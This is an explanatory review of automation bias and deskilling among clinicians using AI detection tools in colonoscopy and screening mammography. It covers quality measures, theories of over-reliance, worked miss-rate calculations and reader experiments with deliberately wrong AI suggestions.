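# Automation bias and deskilling in AI-assisted colonoscopy and mammography

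## The two tasks, the AI tools and the terms

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than it deserves, so that a person errs when the tool errs. Deskilling is a decline in what a person can do without a tool after a period of using it. Both have become practical concerns in colonoscopy (the examination of the large bowel with a camera) and mammography (the X-ray examination of the breast), where artificial intelligence (AI) now helps doctors look for early disease.

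In both colonoscopy and mammography, the doctor searches images for small abnormalities that are often absent. A missed one goes unnoticed at the time and may appear years later as a cancer, or never. Researchers therefore seldom observe the errors that matter most, so they measure other outcomes. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from differences in which outcomes they measured and whether the AI software was running at the time.

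*Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2026 study of Austrian physicians, describes adoption as uneven across health systems despite the software's strong test results. The tools are commercial products, and some studies of them are large. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 routine colonoscopies with and without a system that Medtronic distributes. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported mammography, included almost 106,000 women, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion*.

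### Inspecting the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a light and a lens up to the caecum, where the large bowel begins, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining for growths called polyps. Most polyps are harmless. Adenomas are benign but can develop into cancer, and the endoscopist can usually remove one during the procedure, so colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it. Serrated lesions can also develop into cancer, by a different route. Jain, Javier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* that these lesions can be flat and covered in mucus, and endoscopists easily overlook them.

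The bowel is folded and bent, so part of its lining stays out of view unless the endoscopist works to expose it. *Improving polyp detection at colonoscopy* (Rajivan and Thayalasekaran, 2023) describes good technique as looking behind folds and bends, inflating the bowel, washing the lining and sucking away fluid. It cites a small study in which four experts scored videos of two endoscopists withdrawing the colonoscope, without knowing who was who. The endoscopist who missed fewer adenomas scored much higher on every point. Longer withdrawal alone may help less than good technique. A study of nearly 24,000 colonoscopies found no significant improvement in polyp detection after one department imposed a seven-minute minimum. American specialist societies still set a minimum for the average withdrawal time in normal examinations, and *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy* (Schoenfeld, 2024) reports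 that they raised it from six minutes to eight in 2024.

Even careful endoscopists miss some adenomas. *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance* cites a meta-analysis of 43 studies in which patients had two examinations in succession. The pooled miss rate was 26% for all adenomas and 9% for advanced adenomas. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026) defines advanced adenomas as those that measure at least 10 mm or look more worrying under the microscope.

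An endoscopist can miss a polyp because it never appears on the screen, or because it appears and goes unnoticed. Computer-aided detection (CADe) helps only with the second problem. The software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp; *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* likens it to a continuous "second observer". It cannot mark a polyp hidden behind a fold that the endoscopist has not examined. The endoscopist still has to decide whether the box contains a polyp or a bubble, and whether to remove anything. In the Norwegian study, the system ran throughout the withdrawal, and the endoscopists had no additional software to classify the polyps they found.

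The software only scans the picture, so the endoscopist still has to expose the lining. A deskilled endoscopist might lose the habit of doing either.

### Reading a screening mammogram

A screening mammogram usually consists of four still images, two of each breast, one taken from above and one at an angle. The radiologist looks for masses, specks of calcium, distorted tissue and differences between the two sides, and decides whether to flag the examination as abnormal. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a mean time of 21 seconds from the appearance of the images to the decision for double reading without AI, though an earlier study it cites recorded 63 seconds.

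Their images came from the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, which invites women aged 40 to 74 every two years. Two radiologists read each examination. If either flags it, two radiologists discuss it and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests or send her a letter saying that all is well. British screening also uses double reading, but invites women aged 50 to 71 every three years, according to *Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*. Under single reading, one radiologist decides whether to recall the woman, and no colleague checks for mistakes.

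Radiologists grade their suspicion of cancer on a standard scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). In a completed assessment, category 1 means nothing abnormal, 2 a benign finding, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious and 5 highly suggestive of cancer. A woman in category 2 returns to routine screening, while category 4 normally leads to a biopsy.

Software has marked medical images for about three decades. The older kind, computer-aided detection (CAD), searched for features that engineers had specified by hand, such as a lesion's shape, size or texture (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*). Current tools use deep learning, which derives the relevant features from large sets of example images.

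AI tools for mammography present their results in different ways. Insight MMG, made by Lunit and used in the Karolinska study, shows a score out of 100 for each breast below the images and places a coloured mark over the suspicious spot if the score reaches 10. Some experiments have instead shown radiologists a proposed BI-RADS category. A proposed category gives the radiologist a judgement to accept or overrule, while a mark only directs attention to a spot. An unmarked image with a low score also suggests that there is no cancer, which is dangerous if the tool has missed one.

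### Where the AI enters breast screening

The opening for automation bias depends on when the radiologist sees the AI's output, if at all. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish three arrangements.

The AI can replace one of the two radiologists. If the remaining radiologist reads without seeing the AI's result, it can't influence that reading. It can still influence the later consensus discussion, where the radiologists may know that a flag came from the software and give it too much or too little weight.

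The AI can also sort examinations by risk before anyone reads them. A programme might then send low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two. The sorting changes what readers expect to find, even if the AI marks nothing on the image. Expectation may have a large effect. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave radiologists 758 old screening examinations, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years, without telling them the proportion. Reading without AI, the radiologists recalled 81% of the women with cancer and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy ones. In the original routine screening, the figures for the same examinations were 61% and 98%. The researchers suggest that the study readers gradually sensed that cancer was common in the set and became more willing to recall women. Other differences may have contributed. The study readers lacked the biopsy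 histories and reports of symptoms that the original readers had, and their false alarms did not send healthy women for needless tests.

Support during reading leaves the most room for automation bias, because the score and marks are in view while the radiologist is still deciding. Six weeks later, the same radiologists read the same images with the AI's output on display. They recalled 75% of the women with cancer and cleared 86% of the healthy women, moving towards the tool's 69% and 96%. They found 16 cancers they had missed in the first reading, but missed 39 they had found then. Some of these changes are due to chance, since nobody reads hundreds of images identically twice. But chance should produce changes in both directions, and one reader changed 102 assessments from abnormal to normal and only four from normal to abnormal. Seventy of those 102 changes were correct. Yielding to the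 tool removed both false alarms and correct detections, so it is hard to call the behaviour simply good or bad.

Having the radiologist read the images unaided before calling up the AI's marks can reduce the problem. Radiologists call this second-reader mode, and it is one of several modes that Brady and colleagues list. Despite the name, the AI does not replace a radiologist. The radiologist forms an independent opinion first, but may still abandon it after seeing the marks.

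### The measures

Most of the evidence is reported as one of the rates below. The PDR-5 figure is from the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists before they used CADe. The sensitivity, specificity and recall figures are from the original Karolinska screening. The ADR and interval-cancer examples are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate (ADR) | Share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma | 70 of 200 colonoscopies: 35% |
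| PDR-5 | Share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 216 of 678 colonoscopies: 31.9% |
| Sensitivity | Share of diseased cases that the reader or tool flags | 232 of 379 women with cancer: 61% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy cases that the reader or tool does not flag | 373 of 379 healthy women: 98% |
| Recall rate | Share of all screened women whom the radiologists call back for tests | 238 of 758 women: 31% |
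| Interval-cancer rate | Cancers that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due, per 1,000 women screened | 17 among 10,000 women: 1.7 per 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity usually trade off, because a radiologist who flags more readily catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. A change in one is therefore hard to interpret without the other. The recall rate of 31% is high because half the women in the sample had cancer. Sánchez reports that in an early analysis of MASAI, radiologists using standard double reading recalled 2.0% of women.

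Interval cancers count as misses when sensitivity is calculated. If screening had found 60 cancers in the 10,000 women of the last example, its sensitivity would be 60 out of 77, or 78%. Not every interval cancer was overlooked at screening, since some tumours grow fast enough to appear between two screens. More interval cancers accumulate when the gap between screens is longer, which is one reason the Swedish figure of 61% looks low.

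PDR-5 is easier to measure than ADR because the endoscopist can immediately judge a polyp's size against the forceps or wire snare, whereas only a pathologist can confirm that it is an adenoma. Pedersen and colleagues explain that Norway's endoscopy registry, Gastronet, uses PDR-5 in place of ADR for this reason, and that the two rates correlate. However, PDR-5 includes polyps that are not adenomas and excludes small adenomas, so a PDR-5 of 32% does not represent the same performance as an ADR of 32%.

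### Why ADR matters, and what it leaves out

ADR is the main measure in the colonoscopy debate. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE, 2024) lists it among the priority indicators it issued with the American College of Gastroenterology. The target is at least 35% across a mix of screening, follow-up and diagnostic examinations. That figure excludes patients who come because of a positive stool test, for whom the societies set a separate target of 50%, as Schoenfeld notes. Two endoscopists may therefore have very different rates just because they see different patients.

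The case for ADR rests on its link with later cancer. *Adenoma detection rate and risk of colorectal cancer and death* measured that link and identified 712 interval cancers. Patients of the doctors in the lowest fifth for ADR had 9.8 cases per 10,000 person-years of follow-up, against 4.8 in the highest fifth. After adjustment, each extra percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk. Taken at face value, this means that patients of a doctor five points below a colleague have about a 16% higher risk. Improvement seems to matter too. In a national screening programme, *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* found that patients of endoscopists who reached or stayed in the top fifth had roughly a quarter of the interval cancer risk of patients whose endoscopists' rates did not rise.

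Both studies are observational, and a doctor who finds more adenomas may also remove them more completely. Counting cancers directly would be better, but it takes many patients and long follow-up. An endoscopy unit can calculate an ADR from its own records.

ADR is only a rough proxy for cancers prevented, because an examination counts once whether the endoscopist finds one adenoma or six. Jain and colleagues warn of a "one and done" effect, in which the endoscopist looks less hard after the first find, and they note that ADR does not measure whether the removal was complete. The adenomas that AI helps to find may also not be typical. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 randomised trial, found that the extra adenomas were mainly diminutive and that the two groups were comparable in advanced ones. Tiny polyps are the easiest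 to miss and the least likely to become cancer. Cancers therefore need not fall in proportion when ADR rises with the software on, or rise in proportion when ADR falls with it off, since the effect depends on which adenomas the endoscopist starts or stops finding.

### Tool on or tool off

One question separates the two worries: was the tool on or off when the error occurred?

If the AI tool was on, the error may reflect automation bias or automation complacency. Automation bias shows in the decision, as a commission or an omission error. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when a radiologist who would have cleared a harmless shadow recalls the woman because the software proposes category 4. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not flag it. Researchers have deliberately induced such errors in experiments, and Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy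 fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. Brady and colleagues add that fatigue and staff shortages may strengthen the bias.

Complacency occurs earlier, during the search, when a clinician checks less carefully because they expect the tool to catch problems. It overlaps with automation bias. If a clinician glances hurriedly at a breast the tool hasn't marked and misses a cancer, the hurried glance is complacency and the missed cancer is an omission error. Both happen with the tool on, so researchers can't tell them apart by asking whether it was on or off. They have to observe how the clinician searched.

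Deskilling is a decline in clinicians' unaided performance, meaning their results with the tool off, after they have used it for some time. A low figure alone does not show a decline; showing one requires a measurement from before the tool was introduced. In the best-known example, from colonoscopy, ADR in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after Polish centres adopted AI. Pedersen and colleagues designed their study to include a baseline, recording each endoscopist before CADe, during its use and after its removal.

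Automation bias and deskilling can each occur without the other. A radiologist whose skills are intact can follow incorrect advice from an AI tool on the first day of using it, and an endoscopist can get worse at finding polyps without AI despite never having mistaken a false AI marking for a polyp.

The question sorts errors by circumstance, but their cause may still be in doubt. After years of using the software, an endoscopist may miss a polyp while it is running because of a lost skill that the boxes usually conceal. An endoscopist whose detection rate falls in the first weeks without boxes may only be waiting for prompts that no longer come. That habit could fade quickly, but a simple before-and-after comparison will count the fall as deskilling.

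## Theories of over-reliance, with a worked calculation

### From the cockpit to the clinic

People who studied pilots and plant operators worried about over-reliance before doctors did. In 1983 Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in industrial control. Engineers automated the routine work to get rid of human error, which left operators to watch the process and step in when it failed, without the daily practice that stepping in required. Her paper already contains both of today's worries, poor monitoring and lost skill. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on mammography software by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, begins its history of the subject with her paper.

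Mosier and colleagues introduced the phrase "automation bias" in 1998, after studying pilots in a simulated flight. Their definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They also introduced the distinction between omission and commission errors. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had called over-reliance "misuse" and distinguished it from "disuse", in which people ignore warnings they should heed.

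Skitka and colleagues then tested students on simulated flight-monitoring tasks, telling them that the automated aid sometimes failed but the other instruments never did. Students with the aid did better than students without it when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong. Many followed the wrong advice even though the reliable instruments contradicted it. As Alberdi and colleagues point out, a radiologist has no such reliable instrument, only the X-ray and the software's reading of it, so it is harder to call trust in the software a plain mistake.

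An air traffic controller looking for a collision course and a radiologist looking for a tumour both search a cluttered display for a rare pattern, and misses and false alarms have consequences in both jobs. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from several fields with health care in mind. They estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms, so clinicians who would err in 10% of cases unaided would err in about 12.6% after wrong advice. They identified workload, task complexity and time pressure among the influences on automation bias.

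In 2017, Lyell and Coiera reviewed automation bias and "verification complexity", the mental work of checking a tool's output. The idea fits image reading well. An endoscopist can check a box on the screen by looking inside it, but to confirm that the software hasn't missed anything, they have to search the whole picture, as they would without it. On this reasoning, omission errors should be harder to prevent than commission errors.

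### How a clinician comes to rely too much

One explanation for over-reliance is that trusting a tool with part of a task frees attention for the rest. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, note that this improves performance when the trust is well placed. It does harm when the user stops checking and the tool fails. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over. A tool's marks can also draw attention to the wrong places. One CAD product placed an average of two prompts on each case, most of them false, and dismissing false prompts leaves readers less time for the rest of the image. Eye tracking offers some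 direct support for the attention explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists in a 2026 experiment looked less at cancers that the AI had missed.

A clinician may also look carefully but then let the tool decide. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think through what they have. CAD's designers meant the marks only to direct attention, but observers found that British readers also used them to interpret what they saw. One reader, unsure about a dense breast, decided to recall the woman because of a prompt and probably would not have done so without it. Others treated a missing prompt as a reason not to recall, which the product's labelling expressly warned against.

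Alberdi and colleagues suggest a subtler form of over-reliance, in which a reader who knows that prompts are coming may provisionally clear a borderline case that they would have recalled if reading alone. If the software then marks nothing, the case stays cleared. The reader has followed the rules and never changed a decision because of a missing prompt, yet the software has determined the outcome. If this happens, reading the images before calling up the marks gives less protection than it seems to.

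Diffused responsibility is a social explanation for over-reliance. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes people handing responsibility to the system along with the task and becoming less vigilant. The evidence, from flight simulators, is mixed. *Check the box!* cites one experiment in which being responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias, as the theory predicts. In another, two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people deciding alone. The crews should have done worse if sharing a task were enough to weaken vigilance, or better if a colleague were a good safeguard. For breast screening, this result suggests that two radiologists who see the same AI output may not check each other as well as two who read without it.

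Low prevalence reinforces the habit of assuming that an image the AI leaves unmarked is clear. Fewer than 1% of women who attend screening have cancer (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003, *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*). In a hypothetical programme with 60 cancers among 10,000 women, an AI tool that misses 10% of the cancers and wrongly marks 10% of the healthy women would leave 8,952 examinations unmarked, six of them with cancer. A radiologist who cleared every unmarked examination without looking would be wrong about once in 1,500 times, so daily work would give them almost no reason to doubt the assumption.

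In many settings, endoscopists find adenomas in a third or more of colonoscopies, so assuming that a patient has none is much less reliable than assuming that a mammogram shows no cancer. The assumption is still very likely to be correct for any particular stretch of bowel lining.

Alberdi and colleagues caution that nobody has established which of the proposed causes predominates. They also expect the size of the bias to depend on prevalence, which is a problem because most experiments use far more cancers than a screening clinic would see. They repeat Moray's objection that the word "complacency" blames the operator, when the design of the tool is often at fault. For example, if a tool places many false prompts on images of normal breasts, its users learn that only an image without prompts is informative.

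### How skill might decay

Macnamara and colleagues also treat lost skill as separate from bias and complacency, because they expect bias and complacency to end when the tool is removed. They draw on research which found that skilled performance declines when people stop practising, and more so in tasks that demand mental effort than in mainly physical ones. People can also stop practising one part of a task while still performing the whole. An AI assistant takes over some of the mental work, such as recognising a pattern or judging what it means, so a clinician may work every day and still get little practice at what the tool does.

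The closest evidence came from pilots. Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with high levels of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next step and recognising a failed instrument.

The account predicts that experts will lose skill gradually and may not notice. A surgeon who stops operating knows that they are out of practice, but a radiologist who reads with AI every day sees good results and has little reason to ask how many of them depend on the software. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that finer abilities could decline, such as telling similar abnormalities apart or noticing subtle ones.

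Trainees who learn with AI assistance might never acquire the skill. Macnamara and colleagues imagine an experiment that randomly assigns learners to practise with or without a good AI assistant. They predict that the assisted group would improve faster and score higher during practice, but do worse than the other group once the assistant was removed. High scores during assisted training would therefore be a poor measure of what a trainee had learned, and both trainee and supervisor could mistake them for competence. The prediction does not cover software designed to teach learners to work independently.

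*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this failure to develop an ability "never-skilling". It adds "mis-skilling", in which a clinician at any stage of a career learns the tool's errors as if they were correct.

The account is a theory, and in 2024 its proponents knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. It is also uncertain whether findings about autopilots apply to AI. Macnamara and colleagues argue that AI can be expected to erode skill more than autopilots do, because it takes over more of the thinking. But a CADe system mainly takes over spotting lesions, which is more like instrument scanning, a skill the pilots largely kept, than like the planning skills they lost.

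Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose a more hopeful explanation, "skill reallocation". An endoscopist with reliable prompts may practise frame-by-frame watching less and put the effort into exposing hidden lining or judging which lesions matter. They consider this unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, replying for the Polish study, point instead to the decline in pilots' manual skills, though they describe their own work as hypothesis-generating. A fall in detection without AI is compatible with both views, so telling them apart would also require measuring whether exposure of the lining and judgement of lesions had improved.

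### When following the tool is reasonable

In one simulation, clinicians prescribed for 20 invented cases, saw advice that might be right or wrong, and could then change their prescription. The advice improved the decision in 13.1% of cases, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019). *Beyond Time Saved* puts changes from a correct first judgement to a wrong one at about 5%. Ignoring all advice would have prevented these errors but also lost the improvements, which were more than twice as common. Counting every change toward the advice as bias would therefore count most of the improvements as bias too.

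The same applies to an image without marks. In the hypothetical screening programme, a woman's chance of having cancer was 1 in 167 before the AI analysed her images and about 1 in 1,500 after it left them unmarked. A reader should take that drop into account. Alberdi and colleagues therefore call it "normatively incorrect" to demand that readers disregard missing prompts, since doing so would make their decisions worse. Readers go wrong when they treat a small chance as zero or let an average override what they can see in the particular image. A mass with spiky edges, for example, is still suspicious if the software hasn't marked it.

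Sánchez similarly distinguishes calibrated from uncalibrated reliance. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms a view first, treats the tool's output as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician defers to the tool when they disagree. He presents these as ends of a continuum and has not observed clinicians dividing into two types.

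Macnamara and colleagues cite reviews by Parasuraman and Manzey and by Wickens and Dixon that conclude automation does more harm than good below roughly 70% accuracy, at least under heavy workload. Some users kept relying on less accurate systems and would have done better with none. The figure does not transfer easily to screening mammography, where software that never marked anything would be more than 99% accurate because more than 99% of the women are healthy. The reader needs to know how often the tool misses cancers, how often it marks healthy tissue, and on what kinds of lesion it fails.

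Even with that knowledge, a reader may not be able to give the right weight to an image with no prompts. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that reactions to missing prompts are partly involuntary. They also don't expect experience to solve the problem, because people who work with a good tool learn that it can fail but usually doesn't.

### A hypothetical reader and tool

The cost of over-reliance depends on how often the tool fails and on what the reader does when it fails. Strigini and colleagues expressed this for CAD in a formula that applies equally to newer tools. For patients who have a lesion:

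**Pair's miss rate = (share the AI finds × reader's miss rate on those) + (share the AI misses × reader's miss rate on those)**

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI misses 10% of 1,000 lesions and a reader working alone misses 20%. The reader accepts every correct flag, so the pair finds the 900 lesions that the AI flags. If the reader still misses 20% of the other 100, the pair misses 20 lesions, or 2% of the total.

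If the reader relies on the AI so heavily that they miss 60% of the lesions it fails to flag, the pair misses 60 lesions, or 6%. Over-reliance has tripled the misses, and 40 patients have lost a diagnosis that an equally skilled but more vigilant reader would have made. The pair still misses far fewer lesions than the reader alone, who misses 200. A trial comparing reading with and without AI would therefore show a large benefit and could easily fail to detect the bias.

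The example ignores false alarms, so a reader who recalled every patient would appear perfect. It also assumes that the reader never dismisses a correct flag, but real readers do, perhaps because so many other flags are false. If the over-reliant reader also dismissed 10% of the correct flags, the reader and the AI together would miss another 90 lesions, or 15% of lesions in all. If the reader dismissed about 16% of the correct flags, the pair would do no better than a reader working alone.

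The example assumes that the AI's misses are no harder for the reader than other lesions, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without CAD. The software tended to mark cancers that readers would have found anyway and to miss those they would have missed. Suppose the 100 lesions that the AI misses in the example are so faint that the reader alone would miss 50 of them. The pair would then miss 5% of lesions without any automation bias. If the reader missed 60 of those 100 with the AI on, a researcher could attribute only ten of the misses to over-reliance, because the reader would have missed 50 anyway.

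This is why a high miss rate on cases where the tool fails does not prove automation bias. Researchers also need to know how readers perform on the same images without the tool. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers a set with 30 cancers, 20 of which CAD had failed to mark correctly. The readers did surprisingly badly, so the team gave the same images to 19 other readers without CAD to find out whether the cancers were simply hard. On cancers with no prompts, the readers without CAD caught 54% and those with it caught 33%, according to the later chapter. These cancers were hard, and CAD seems to have made readers miss more of them. The team could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so differences between the readers may explain part of the gap. AuntMinnie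 reports that in the 2026 eye-tracking experiment, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested no cancer. This drop of 32 percentage points is not far from the 40 in the invented example.

When the AI is switched off, the reader's miss rate returns to 20%. The rise from 2% or 6% reflects only the loss of the tool's help and would occur even if the reader's skill had not declined. Suppose instead that after some years the reader's unaided miss rate has grown to 25%. With the AI off, the five extra percentage points are due to deskilling. With the AI on, a reader who stays vigilant now misses 25% of the 100 unflagged lesions, so the combined miss rate of reader and AI rises from 2% to 2.5%. A department that monitored only its AI-assisted results would hardly notice the change. A department that compared results with and without AI at the end of the period would overstate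 deskilling if it attributed the whole 22.5-point difference to it.

The AI may also become less accurate, for example when a hospital uses it on images unlike those it was trained on. The table shows the pair's miss rate if the reader keeps accepting every correct flag. The reader's miss rate without the AI stays at 20%.

| Lesions the AI misses | Reader misses 20% of these | Reader misses 60% of these | Reader misses all of these |
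|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 30% | 6% | 18% | 30% |
| 40% | 8% | 24% | 40% |

A reader who stays vigilant is well protected against a failing AI. An over-reliant reader would do better alone if the AI missed more than a third of the lesions, and a reader who depends on it completely would do better alone if it missed more than 20%.

Improving the AI can also make the reader and AI perform worse together. Sorkin and Woods concluded in 1985 that tuning a computer as if it worked alone does not always give the best results when a person works with it. Suppose a manufacturer cuts the AI's miss rate from 10% to 5%, but the reader, impressed by the new version, now overlooks 60% of the lesions it misses, up from 20%. The pair's miss rate rises from 2% (10% × 20%) to 3% (5% × 60%).

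## Reader experiments with wrong AI advice on mammograms

In a screening clinic, nobody knows at the time which of a tool's suggestions are wrong. Experimenters therefore use old mammograms with known outcomes. Some insert errors into the advice, and others choose images on which a real tool has already failed. Both methods let them count how often readers err when the advice is wrong.

### A purported AI with planted errors

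In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a sham AI system. Pictures accompanying the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show the program loading an image, appearing to evaluate it, and displaying a result with a heat map that the radiologist can switch off. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

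The table shows how often readers assigned the right category. The experience figures come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* and cover mammography only. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives longer averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, apparently for radiology as a whole.

| Readers | Mean mammography experience | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
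|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced readers correctly assessed two or three of the 12 mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion, and very experienced readers five or six. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong suggestions to sway less experienced readers but was surprised that they also swayed experts.

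In the experiment, readers given wrong advice were right in 20 to 45% of cases and wrong in 55 to 80%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues mistakenly cite the first range as the share of cases in which readers followed the advice. The second range isn't exactly that share either, because a reader can reject the AI's wrong category and choose another wrong one.

Following a suggested category that is too high is a commission error. Less experienced readers were clearly more biased by such suggestions. Inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 on the study's index of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

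Inexperienced readers also gave the system a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and their own ratings two out of ten. The system had been right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, or 76%. Deferring to the system is sensible for someone who holds those two opinions, but the opinions were mistaken. The ten correct suggestions at the start had encouraged them.

### The missing unaided reading

Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without the purported AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment therefore compares right advice with wrong advice, and the gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers combines the accuracy they gained from right advice with the accuracy they lost from wrong advice. If they would have rated half the mammograms correctly on their own, right advice raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 30. If they would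 have rated only 25% correctly, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about five points, and right advice accounts for nearly all of the gap.

A later study gives a rough idea of how beginners in the German experiment would have scored without AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten Romanian radiology residents with three to twelve months of breast-imaging experience read images without AI. The residents chose the same category as a panel of two experts in 46.6% of readings. The two studies used different images and standards of correctness, so the figure does not carry over directly. Still, it suggests that the beginners in the German experiment would have scored well below 80% without help, and that a good part of the gap arose because correct suggestions improved their scores.

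It is also unclear whether readers saw the same images with right and wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, says they did. But the experiment's abstract describes a single set of 40 mammograms, 12 of them with wrong categories, and does not mention swapping right and wrong advice between readers. If those 12 were harder than the other 28, readers would have done worse on them whatever the advice. The difference in difficulty could hardly explain the whole 60-point gap, but it could explain some of it.

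It is similarly unclear whether experience protects readers from wrong advice. Very experienced readers scored higher on the 12 mammograms with wrong advice, but they may have been better at rating the images, more resistant to the suggestion, or both. All three groups did about equally well with right advice, but this doesn't rule out a difference in skill, because even a weak reader could score well by agreeing.

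An experiment on brain scans did include an unaided reading. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for weak, bulging arteries with and without AI. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of cases that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. This supports the idea that experts resist false marks, but each group contributed only 30 readings in each condition. A mark on an artery is also probably easier to check than a category for a whole breast.

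Sánchez notes that the readings in the German experiment had no clinical consequences and that the AI's 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become wary, so readers might be more likely to follow any single error from a more reliable tool. Such a tool would still do less harm overall because it makes fewer errors. Readers may also have been less careful than usual because they knew no patient was at stake. It is hard to say whether these differences led the experiment to overstate or understate automation bias in clinical practice.

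The outcome was agreement on a category, and many disagreements have no effect on treatment. Confusing categories 1 and 2 changes nothing for the woman, whereas moving from 3 to 4 usually means a biopsy. In the Romanian study, only 96 of the 216 ratings that residents changed crossed the line between 3 and 4. A fall in correct categories from 80% to 20% therefore doesn't mean that the share of cancers found fell by the same amount. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite a study with an outcome closer to patients. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), a pilot study of explanations and priming, wrong advice led radiologists to miss 16% of cancers.

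Automation bias may partly be a general readiness to take advice when unsure, whether the advice comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by about the same amount under both labels.

Filippo Pesapane led a 2026 experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan that added an unaided session. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 examinations, half of them showing cancer, in sessions at least a month apart. The researchers shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category without telling the readers. When readers saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings, or 36%. When they decided first and saw the advice afterwards, they changed a correct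 rating to the wrong one in 61 of 180, or 34%.

The 36% probably includes some coincidences, because readers often differ from the reference by one category without any prompting and will sometimes land on the planted error by accident. Romanian residents reading alone were exactly one category off in 42% of readings. Breast radiologists should match the error by accident less often than residents, but still sometimes. The 34% is more persuasive, because these readers had already written down the right answer and then gave it up. It also weakens the case for relying on an unaided first look as a safeguard.

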